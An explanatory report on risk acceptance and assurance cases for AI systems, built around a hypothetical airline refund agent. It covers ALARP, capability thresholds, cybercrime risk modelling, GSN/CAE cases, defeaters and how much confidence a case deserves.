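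Pan and colleagues call for shared field records that link each failure to the amount of use, the system's version, tools and permissions, and the severity of the result. The airline can start with its own logs. It should count requests to measure the rate of wrong payments, and booking lookups to measure the rate of disclosures, since each lookup could open the wrong booking. If a new version made twice as many lookups per request, disclosures per request could double even though the agent was no more likely to go wrong on each lookup. With both counts, the engineers could see that they should reduce the number of lookups.

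## How is it decided whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

To decide whether the airline should use its refund agent, the risk manager has to combine the failure rate with the cost of each failure and compare the result with a limit. The airline then goes ahead, adds safeguards or drops the plan.

### The risk management process

Ziosi and colleagues base their five stages (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) on ISO 31000 and its counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 23894. Mitigation is part of what ISO 31000 calls treatment. For the refund agent, the airline would first state what the agent is for, who will use it and how people might misuse it, and set criteria for how much risk it will accept. Once a team had identified and estimated the risks, the risk manager would compare them with those criteria. The airline would reduce any risk that was too high, and the team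 would analyse it again.

Under ISO 31000, treatment can also mean accepting a risk or transferring it, for example to an insurer. Insurance would protect the airline's finances but not the passengers whose data leaked, so Ziosi and colleagues count a measure as treatment only if it reduces harm. Guide 51 ranks these measures by effectiveness. Safe design, such as an agent that cannot open other passengers' bookings, comes first. Guards, such as the payment check, come next. Information for users, such as a reminder to check the refund, comes last.

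The airline should set its criteria before it sees any estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes this harder, though it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

### Why the average loss can mislead

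Suppose the agent exactly meets its target and makes one serious failure a month. In 99% of cases the failure costs the airline $1,000. In the other 1% it costs $1 million, perhaps because the agent leaks many passengers' data and they sue. The expected loss, or long-run average, is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 a month

The million-dollar failures make up 91% of this total, although they happen only about once every eight years. Severity is *heavy-tailed* when rare, extreme cases account for much of the total harm, as they do here.

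Almost every month costs $1,000, and no month costs $10,990. The average monthly cost is $1,000 in a year without a million-dollar failure and $84,250 in a year with one.

The airline may not see the danger in its records either. After five years and 60 serious failures, there is a 55% chance that none has cost $1 million. The average recorded loss would then be $1,000, about one eleventh of the true figure. The zero-failure bound also applies here. With no large failure among the 60, the airline can conclude at 95% confidence only that large ones make up no more than about 5% of the total, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $1,000 to about $50,000 a month.

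Small changes in the estimate of the rare case also matter far more than changes in the estimate of the ordinary one:

| Assumption | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $10,990 |
| Ordinary failures cost $2,000 instead of $1,000 | $11,980 |
| 2% of failures cost $1 million | $20,980 |
| 0.5% of failures cost $1 million | $5,995 |

Better information about ordinary failures would hardly change the result, so the team should spend its time on the rare ones. The airline can also make the expected loss less sensitive to the uncertain share of rare failures by limiting the largest possible loss. If narrower permissions cut that loss from $1 million to $50,000, the expected loss would fall to $1,490 a month. Doubling the share of rare failures would then raise it only to $1,980.

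The average loss also doesn't reflect how much a single loss would hurt. The agent has about an 11% chance of causing at least one million-dollar loss in a year. A large airline could absorb such a loss, but a small one might go bankrupt. The airline could therefore limit both the average loss and the chance of losing more than a given sum. Pan and colleagues similarly want AI benchmarks to report severity and extreme results instead of averages.

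### Rules for accepting risk

One common rule is a fixed numerical limit, such as the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many regulators use the same one-in-a-million figure for individuals, but their limits for large accidents vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

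A fixed limit works only if the risk estimate is accurate enough to compare with it. The limit also has to apply to the combined risk from all the hazards. If the airline listed 20 hazards and kept each just below the same limit, the combined risk could be almost 20 times that limit. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

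Many industries add a second rule for risks that are neither clearly unacceptable nor clearly negligible. The operator must make these risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that comes from a British law of 1974. Typically, the operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a safeguard costs $8,000 a month and would prevent half of the million-dollar failures, saving $5,000 a month on average. It would fail an ordinary comparison, but under ALARP the airline would probably have to install it, because the cost is only 1.6 times the benefit. If large failures made up 0.1% of the total instead of 1%, the safeguard would save only $500 a month and cost 16 times its benefit. Applying ALARP therefore depends on the same uncertain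 estimate of rare cases. Critics also say that ALARP is vague and encourages too much caution.

A third approach compares the new system with what it replaces. European transport regulators use a version called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. If the airline's staff made one serious error in 5,000 requests, an agent that made one in 10,000 would seem to pass.

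This approach assumes that the old level of risk was acceptable and that the agent's errors are like the clerks'. The errors may differ in how many passengers they affect. A clerk who misunderstands a fare rule affects only the passengers that clerk serves, but the agent could apply the same misunderstanding to every passenger. The airline should therefore compare the worst days as well as the average error rates.

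AI developers often make a looser comparison based on *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline might be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If a company allowed each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth new model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.

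*Safety integrity levels* turn a risk limit into a requirement for a particular safeguard. They come from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
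| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The standard deals with physical harm, but the refund example can illustrate the arithmetic. Without a further safeguard, million-dollar failures occur 0.12 times a year. If the airline will accept only one such failure every 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, the safeguard may fail at most once in every 120 times it is needed (0.001 ÷ 0.12), which corresponds to level 2.

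A higher level also requires stricter design and checking methods, because testing alone often cannot show that software is reliable enough. The calculation assumes that no common cause, such as a wrong booking record, makes the agent and the safeguard fail together.

### Estimating risk without failure data

The airline can estimate the probability of ordinary failures by counting them, but this doesn't work for a loss that has never happened. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with reactor accidents, so they used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks an accident into steps whose probabilities are easier to estimate. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large application of this method was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

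That study combined fault trees with *event trees*, which start from one initial event and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose the refund agent opens a stranger's booking ten times a year. A filter on its replies misses one such disclosure in ten, and one passenger in 20 who receives a stranger's details publishes them. The expected number of published leaks is

10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year

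or one every 20 years. The airline can measure the first two numbers in tests, but it has to make a judgement about the third.

The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system fails. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, consider this assumption a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings. They also warn that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

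Some assessors avoid exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors trace the paths from a feature of an AI system to a harm in society, working forwards with event trees and backwards with fault trees. They use reference examples to choose a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. If they disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates.

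Bands avoid false precision, but they do not remove uncertainty. If assessors know likelihood and severity only to within a factor of ten each, the risk could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they accept this uncertainty to cover more risks.

### A test case: AI and cybercrime

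Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to produce actual numbers. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and calculated the expected annual loss from each:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, all of which had to succeed. They first estimated the loss without AI, mainly from records of past attacks. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve computer security problems of a given difficulty.

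No data link test scores to crime, so the researchers relied on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, gives an example of the kind of question they asked: if a certain task is the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware?

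The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers used a modified Delphi method. The core principles of Delphi are repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again.

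This took so much time that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They combined the answers in a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

The AI of 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated loss fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. Narrower ranges leave out extreme losses, which lowers the average even if AI doesn't reduce the risk.

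Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware attacks on small businesses, so their answers can be compared directly. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The other eight results, which rest on simulated experts alone, may therefore be too low.

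As in the refund example, rare cases had a large effect on the average. The human experts' estimates were so skewed that the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find extreme losses hard to judge and suggest modelling them separately. Their models also assume that defences don't improve, which could make the estimates too high.

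They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree and which steps of an attack deserve attention. Such estimates may also become harder to check. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks carried out without AI, which provide the baseline, will be increasingly difficult to identify.

### Can capability thresholds replace risk limits?

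Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use *capability thresholds* instead of risk limits. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might require stronger security once a model can usefully help someone make a biological weapon.

The airline could set a similar rule that staff must approve refunds once the agent is able to pay out more than $5,000. This rule would be easy to check, but it would not show how often the agent would make a large wrong payment or whether staff approval would reduce the risk enough.

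Ziosi and colleagues make the same objection to developers' capability thresholds. A capability shows that harm is possible, but the risk also depends on who wants to cause it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Without estimating how likely the harm is, a developer cannot easily show that its safeguards are strong enough. Capability thresholds also work poorly for some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, that tests of a model's performance may not reveal.

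Thresholds based only on capability can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability may cause little harm if criminals cannot access the model or if society has strengthened its defences.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons for developers to rely on capability thresholds for now. Developers can test what a model does much more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Estimating risk also requires information that is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A company that wants to release a model could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate of risk.

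*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect capability thresholds to a risk limit. A developer would first state a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then use a risk model to derive pairs of measurable thresholds. The first threshold in each pair is set on a *key risk indicator*, which might be the model's score on a test of hacking ability. The second is set on a *key control indicator* and specifies how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that score.

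The calculation is easy for the refund agent. Suppose the airline will tolerate one disclosure a year. If tests suggest that the agent will try to open a stranger's booking 100 times a year, the access control must block 99% of the attempts. If it will try 1,000 times, the control must block 99.9%. Any two of the three numbers (the tolerance, the number of attempts and the share blocked) determine the third.

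For a frontier model, the developer would need to know how a test score translates into harm. This requires estimates like those of Murray and colleagues, which can differ tenfold depending on who makes them. Campos and colleagues reply that developers already accept some level of risk whenever they choose safeguards, but don't state it. An explicit limit would at least let outsiders challenge the decision.

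The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koessler and colleagues also want developers to define risk limits and use them to help set capability thresholds, but they would let the limits only inform decisions, not determine them, until estimates improve. Both sides think regulators should ultimately set the limits, as they do in aviation, because the public bears much of the risk. Given how far the cybercrime estimates diverged, it seems right not to treat the limits as strict rules yet.

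Developers can still allow for the uncertainty by adding a safety margin. For example, if an estimate could be ten times too low, they could require the estimate to be at most a tenth of the limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin to cover incomplete testing, later improvements in a model's abilities, and people getting around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out a safety margin.

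## How does an assurance case justify trust in an AI system?

The airline now has a list of hazards, an error rate from testing and a limit on acceptable risk. It still has to explain why these justify using the refund agent. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that other people can check it.

Many safety standards instead list the design and checking methods that engineers should use at each safety integrity level. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that such lists work poorly for machine learning. The lists were written for conventional software and do not state how much each method reduces failures, so engineers cannot tell whether a new method for AI is as effective as an old one. Many models also cannot meet the limits on failure rates. A safeguard at the highest level may fail at most once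 in 10,000 demands, whereas Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of trained classifiers between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

An auditor can check that a company followed every step of a standard, but the standard doesn't include the reason those steps make a particular product safe. In an assurance case, the company has to give that reason, and the auditor can dispute it.

### Parts and notations

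Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. They use different names for similar parts:

| Part | Refund example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: a statement that is either true or false | The agent makes at most one serious error in 10,000 requests | Goal | Claim |
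| Argument: the reason the support is sufficient | The test requests are a random sample of real ones | Strategy | Argument |
| Evidence: a record of something observed | The test report | Solution | Evidence |
| Context: information that fixes what a claim means | The definition of a serious error | Context | Usually part of the claim |
| Assumption: a statement the argument depends on | Booking records show the right fare | Assumption | Side claim |
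| Defeater: a reason for doubt | The checkers may have missed errors | Not in the basic notation | Not in the basic notation |

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has separate shapes for context and assumptions, and uses a small diamond to mark a claim that still needs work. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer symbols and puts an argument between a claim and its support, which makes missing reasoning easier to notice. The notation probably matters less than the quality of the argument, since a bad argument can look tidy in either.

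### A case for the refund agent

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard top claim for AI systems in the US Department of Defense. The claim is that a system used within its defined scope will do what its owners intend and will not introduce unacceptable risks at any point in its life. To adapt it, the airline has to specify the scope, the intended outcomes and the limits on risk. It must include the outcomes because an agent that passed every request to staff would be safe but useless.

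A compact version of the airline's case might be:

```
TOP CLAIM: Within its envelope, the refund agent settles requests as the
airline intends, without unacceptable risk, for as long as the airline uses it
   Context: version 7; passengers who write in English on the airline's
            website about tickets the airline sold
   Context: limits of 1 serious error in 10,000 requests and 1 disclosure a year
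│
├─ 1. HAZARDS: The airline searched for hazards by suitable methods and has
│     a control for each one it found
│     Evidence: separate lists from two teams; FMEA, fault tree and STPA records
│
├─ 2. FAILURE RATE: The agent makes at most 1 serious error in 10,000 requests
│     and settles at least 95% of simple requests without staff
│     Evidence: 29,956 test requests with no serious error found;
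│               97% of the simple ones settled without staff
│     Assumption: the test requests resemble real ones
│     DEFEATER A: the checkers may have missed errors
│
├─ 3. SAFEGUARDS: The payment check and access control keep losses and
│     disclosures within the limits
│     Evidence: 299 attempts to open other passengers' bookings, all blocked;
│               tests of the payment check
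│     Assumption: booking records show the right fare
│     DEFEATER B: one wrong record defeats both the agent and the payment check
│
└─ 4. MONITORING: Staff will notice if the agent leaves its envelope or
      exceeds a limit, and will stop it
      Evidence: a drill in which staff stopped a faulty agent within an hour
```

The argument for the top claim is that the airline has found the important hazards, the agent rarely fails, the safeguards limit the harm when it does, and staff will notice if any of this changes. The agent receives about 14 requests an hour, so if staff responded as quickly as they did in the drill, a fault that ruined every request would affect about 14 passengers before they stopped it.

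The test result enters under claim 2, where 29,956 clean results are just enough to satisfy the zero-failure bound.

The risk limits, which appear at the top as context, determine how much evidence the lower claims need. If the access control must block 99% of attempts to open a stranger's booking, as in the earlier example, the testers need 299 attempts with no failures for 95% confidence. If the airline tightened its limit from one disclosure a year to one in ten years, the control would have to block 99.9%, and the testers would need 2,995 attempts.

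### Two defeaters and their answers

*Defeater Cards* is a proposed form for recording doubts about a case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) has fields for the claim or evidence that a defeater affects, why it matters, who reviewed it, when and where it arises, how the team responds and what risk remains. The airline could record its two defeaters in a shorter version:

| | Defeater A | Defeater B |
|---|---|---|
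| Affects | The test result under claim 2 | The payment check under claim 3 |
| Doubt | The checkers may have missed serious errors | The agent and the check read the same booking record |
| Investigation | Staff hid 200 known errors among the results, and the checkers found 160 | Staff entered a wrong fare in a test record, and the check allowed the overpayment |
| Answer | Collect about 40,000 clean results instead of 29,956 | Compare each refund with the card company's record of the payment |
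| Remaining risk | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones | Tickets bought with vouchers have no card record, so staff handle them |

The checkers found 80% of the planted errors, but a sample of 200 leaves some uncertainty, so the airline assumes they catch only 75%. It therefore needs 29,956 ÷ 0.75, or about 40,000, clean results.

The airline answers defeater A with more evidence, without changing the agent. Defeater B is a real flaw, so the airline has to change the system and then test the new payment check. A team that answers every defeater by rewording the case instead of changing the system is probably not looking hard enough for flaws.

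Reviewers can also check an assurance case against lists of doubts that have arisen in other cases. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists doubts from publicly available safety cases, but leaves testing the list's usefulness to later user studies.

### AMLAS: following a requirement into a trained model

The evidence in the refund case comes from the finished agent. A company that trains its own model can also justify how it did so. York's method for this is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, and each ends with a ready-made GSN argument for the engineers to complete. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to recognise pedestrians at a crossing:

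| Stage | Work on the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take a requirement from the safety analysis of the whole car: at 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position |
| 2. Requirements | Make this measurable: find each position to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and in all expected lighting |
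| 3. Data | Gather images from cameras positioned as they will be on the car, at all times of day, and label pedestrians' positions consistently |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, record the reasons for its type and settings, and test it on internal data |
| 5. Verification | Test it independently on images that the developers have never seen, or prove some of its properties mathematically |
| 6. Deployment | Install it in the car, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor whether the assumptions still hold |

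Work can return to an earlier stage at any time. If the detector failed in the rain during verification, the engineers might need more pictures taken in the rain or a different requirement.

Much of the difficulty lies in the second stage, because tests can't measure danger directly the way they can count pixels. Errors that count equally in an accuracy score can also have very different consequences. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

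Flawed data can undermine an assurance case even when the model learns it perfectly. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure that hospitals would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. They also cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled on labels by resolving their disagreements instead of by majority vote.

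Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a classifier gives the same answer when no pixel in a particular image changes by more than 0.06, but that proof is little evidence of how the classifier performs in rain. The assurance case therefore has to include an argument linking the proven property to the conditions on the road.

At deployment, the rest of the car can compensate for some of the detector's mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using a majority vote over several camera frames to decide whether a pedestrian is present. If the detector were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the detector might miss a pedestrian in dark clothing in all five. Engineers should therefore test the majority decision directly.

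*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under deliberately narrow conditions, so the work shows that engineers can complete such a case for a small component, but not that the system would be safe on real roads.

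AMLAS is harder to apply to the refund agent. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it takes the safety requirements for the wider system as given. The airline did not train the agent's language model and probably cannot inspect the training data. It could still use AMLAS for a small filter that it trains itself to catch other passengers' details in the agent's replies.

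For the language model, the airline could use a modular case. Adler and Klaes describe how a manufacturer can build its case from those of its suppliers. Each supplier guarantees something about its component under stated assumptions, and the manufacturer must show that those assumptions hold. For example, an infrared camera can detect factory workers only if their body heat is visible through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. Similarly, if the airline's supplier tested its model only on short messages, the airline must either limit the length of passengers' messages or test the model on longer ones itself.

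### What Assurance 2.0 adds

People who build a case for a system naturally look for evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of assurance case to counter this bias.

They want each reasoning step to be *deductive*, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Many cases use *inductive* steps, in which the supporting claims only make the claim above them more likely. The top step of the refund case is inductive, since all four supporting claims could be true and the agent could still be dangerous because of a hazard that neither team had found.

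The airline could make the step deductive by adding a side claim that the teams found every hazard that could cause unacceptable harm. It could not prove this claim, because separate teams' lists tend to overlap so little. Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps where nothing better is possible, but want the case to show the gap. With the side claim added, the doubt remains, but a reviewer can see exactly where it lies and ask what the airline has done about it.

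To prevent common mistakes, Assurance 2.0 limits authors to five kinds of step:

- *Evidence incorporation* uses a record to support a claim directly.
- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim with one about something equivalent.
- *Concretion* gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- *Calculation* derives a value from other values.

Assurance 2.0 also encourages engineers to develop *theories* separately from any one case. A theory is a reusable explanation of why a method works and what conditions it needs. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes theories as templates that engineers can fill in to form part of a particular case. A theory of statistical testing would cover the conditions described earlier, such as tests that match real use. Bloomfield and Rushby also include a correct way of judging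 each result among the conditions. Experts can review the theory once, and the airline then only has to show that its tests meet the conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is a reliability claim based on testing, much like the airline's. An engineer starts with the evidence that a system "passed N tests". This is too vague, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts its failures. The engineer changes the claim to say that the system passed N successive tests without failure and had no failures at other times. In the airline's case, if the supplier ran the 29,956-request test four times and reported only a clean run, an agent exactly at the error limit would have about a 19% chance of appearing to pass, instead of 5%.

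#### Evidence that could distinguish a good agent from a bad one

Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater *undercutting* if it shows that the evidence is too weak to support a claim, as Defeater A does. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a serious error in the airline's records.

To find undercutting defeaters, they ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

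weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose a good agent makes one serious error in 100,000 requests and a bad one makes one in 10,000. If a supplier shows the airline 1,000 clean results, this is weak evidence that its agent is the good one. The good agent would produce this result 99% of the time and the bad agent 90% of the time, so the weight of the evidence is only about 0.04. With 29,956 clean results, the probabilities are 74% and 5%, and the weight is about 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to exact numbers here, since most of the exercise's value comes from asking the question.

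#### Building the opposite case

Another way to find defeaters is to ask a separate team to write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The airline could give a few employees a week to make the agent pay the wrong person or reveal a stranger's booking.

The search for doubts can stop when nobody knows of a credible doubt that would change the conclusion, and the team has examined and consciously accepted the smaller doubts that remain. This is still a judgement, and a team with little imagination will stop too early. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and in research projects, but no comparison showing that Assurance 2.0 finds more flaws than an ordinary case. The extra work is easiest to justify for claims that would cause serious harm if wrong.

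### Fairness and privacy in the same case

The earlier example of an attack on a self-driving car showed why safety and security belong in the same assurance case. Kapusta and colleagues would also include evidence on performance, law and ethics, so that reviewers can notice dangers they might miss if they examined each field separately.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for safety cases that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case covers safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity, including the trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical arguments. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as putting more effort into larger risks.

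The refund case could include a fifth claim, that passengers in the same situation get the same decision however well they write English. To test this, the airline could write two versions of each of 2,000 discretionary refund requests, with the same facts but different fluency. If the agent grants only the fluent version in 30 pairs and only the less fluent version in 10, the approval rate is one percentage point higher for the fluent versions, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 points.

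If the airline had set a limit of two points, the agent would pass. But the interval does not include zero, so the agent probably treats less fluent writers slightly worse. No test can determine whether that is acceptable, so the case should state who chose the limit, why, and whether they consulted any of the passengers who would be treated worse.

The assurance case also needs to justify the definition of fairness. The airline might instead have required equal approval rates for both groups. An agent could meet one definition and fail the other if the groups tend to have different kinds of travel problems.

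Privacy can conflict with fairness because the airline may need to know passengers' nationality or disability to check whether the agent disadvantages them on those grounds. Testing with invented requests avoids the need to collect this information, but it creates a new defeater because the requests may not resemble what real passengers write. The airline could address this by asking volunteers from the affected groups to write some of the requests.

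### Reusable templates and a case without right answers

Writing every assurance case from scratch is slow, and many companies that use AI have never written one. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and used them to create reusable templates. They found three recurring weaknesses in the published work. Many cases claimed that a system was no worse than another without showing that the other was safe or setting a numerical limit. Many did not explain how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was. At most about 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment.

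Their templates match types of claim with suitable arguments and evidence. They combine these into patterns for four situations that are common with AI:

- Testing reveals new abilities or hazards.
- Nobody knows the right answers.
- The system keeps changing.
- Several risk limits apply and may conflict.

The pattern for unknown answers was applied to a pilot system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid separately and then resolve their differences. In the pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. There is no correct score to compare with, so the top claim of the assurance case was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The developers chose not to train the model on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with people merely by copying them.

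Lee and colleagues compared the two processes on 200 synthetic bids. The inconsistency rate in the scores was 3.0% with two human reviewers and 2.8% with one human and the AI. They had set an acceptance limit of 5% and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

The template makes this reasoning easy to follow and to challenge. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference between the processes is less than one bid. A process with a true inconsistency rate of 5% would produce six or fewer inconsistent bids in a sample of 200 about 12% of the time, so the sample is too small to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

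The 5% limit does not fit the claim either. The pattern requires a limit on how much worse the new process may be than the old one, but Lee and colleagues applied the limit to the new process's own rate. A process with a rate of 4.9% would have passed, despite being considerably less consistent than two people.

There is also an undercutting defeater, because scores can be consistent but still wrong. For example, the AI and the human reviewer might both favour long, polished bids from large companies. The evaluators could test for this by changing only the company's name or the style of a bid and checking whether the score changes. They could also plant flaws in some bids, such as a missing safety certificate, and count how often each pair of reviewers notices them.

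## How much confidence does an assurance case deserve?

Whoever approves the refund agent has to decide how strongly to believe the assurance case, because the risk to passengers includes the chance that the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express this as a formula, where P is the confidence in the case:

overall risk = P × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if the case is wrong)

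Suppose the airline is 90% confident in its case. If the case is right, the agent makes one serious error in 10,000 requests, and if it is wrong, one in 100. The overall rate is about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the case is wrong. To reduce the overall rate to two in 10,000, the airline would need about 99% confidence, or a safeguard that limits the damage if the case is wrong.

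### How much does one piece of evidence add?

Suppose the airline gives even odds that an agent is safe, and the agent then passes a test. A safe agent passes this test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time. The airline's confidence should rise to only

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 62%

The pass adds little to the airline's confidence because most unsafe agents pass too. A failure would be much more informative and would cut that confidence to about 2%.

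A *confirmation measure* scores how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. The weight that Assurance 2.0 uses is one such measure. Another, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(e | c) / P(e | not c)]

For this test, the ratio inside the brackets is 0.99 / 0.60, or 1.65. Scores from independent tests add up, and six such tests would raise a probability of 50% to 95%. A single test that unsafe agents passed only 5% of the time would do the same. The airline should therefore look for tests that an unsafe agent is likely to fail, instead of collecting more passes on easy ones.

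Confidence also depends on what the airline believed beforehand. If it was already 95% confident, the same weak test would raise its confidence to 97%, and a reader who saw only the final figure might attribute that confidence to the test. To avoid this, Bloomfield and Rushby first use a confirmation measure to decide whether evidence is good enough to include, and then estimate the probability that the claim is true.

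### Why confidence shrinks as a case grows

Suppose the refund case depends on ten independent claims, and the airline is 95% confident in each. The probability that all ten are true is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the airline would need about 99.5% confidence in each. If the claims might not be independent, the ten 5% doubts could add up to 50%, so the airline could guarantee only that the probability of all ten being true is at least 50%.

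If an argument has 100 claims, each held with 95% confidence, multiplying them gives 0.6% confidence in the top claim. This seems too low, since an airline that divided its argument into smaller steps would appear to have a worse agent. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both multiplying confidences and adding doubts. They have dropped these as general methods because the result for the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument.

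Their new method uses a different calculation for each way in which claims can support a conclusion:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| All of them must hold | Multiply the confidences | Staff notice a fault, decide to stop the agent and stop it in time: 95% each gives 86% |
| They are independent reasons to believe the same thing | Multiply the doubts | Tests (95%) and a review of the access rules (90%) both indicate that the agent cannot open strangers' bookings: 99.5% |
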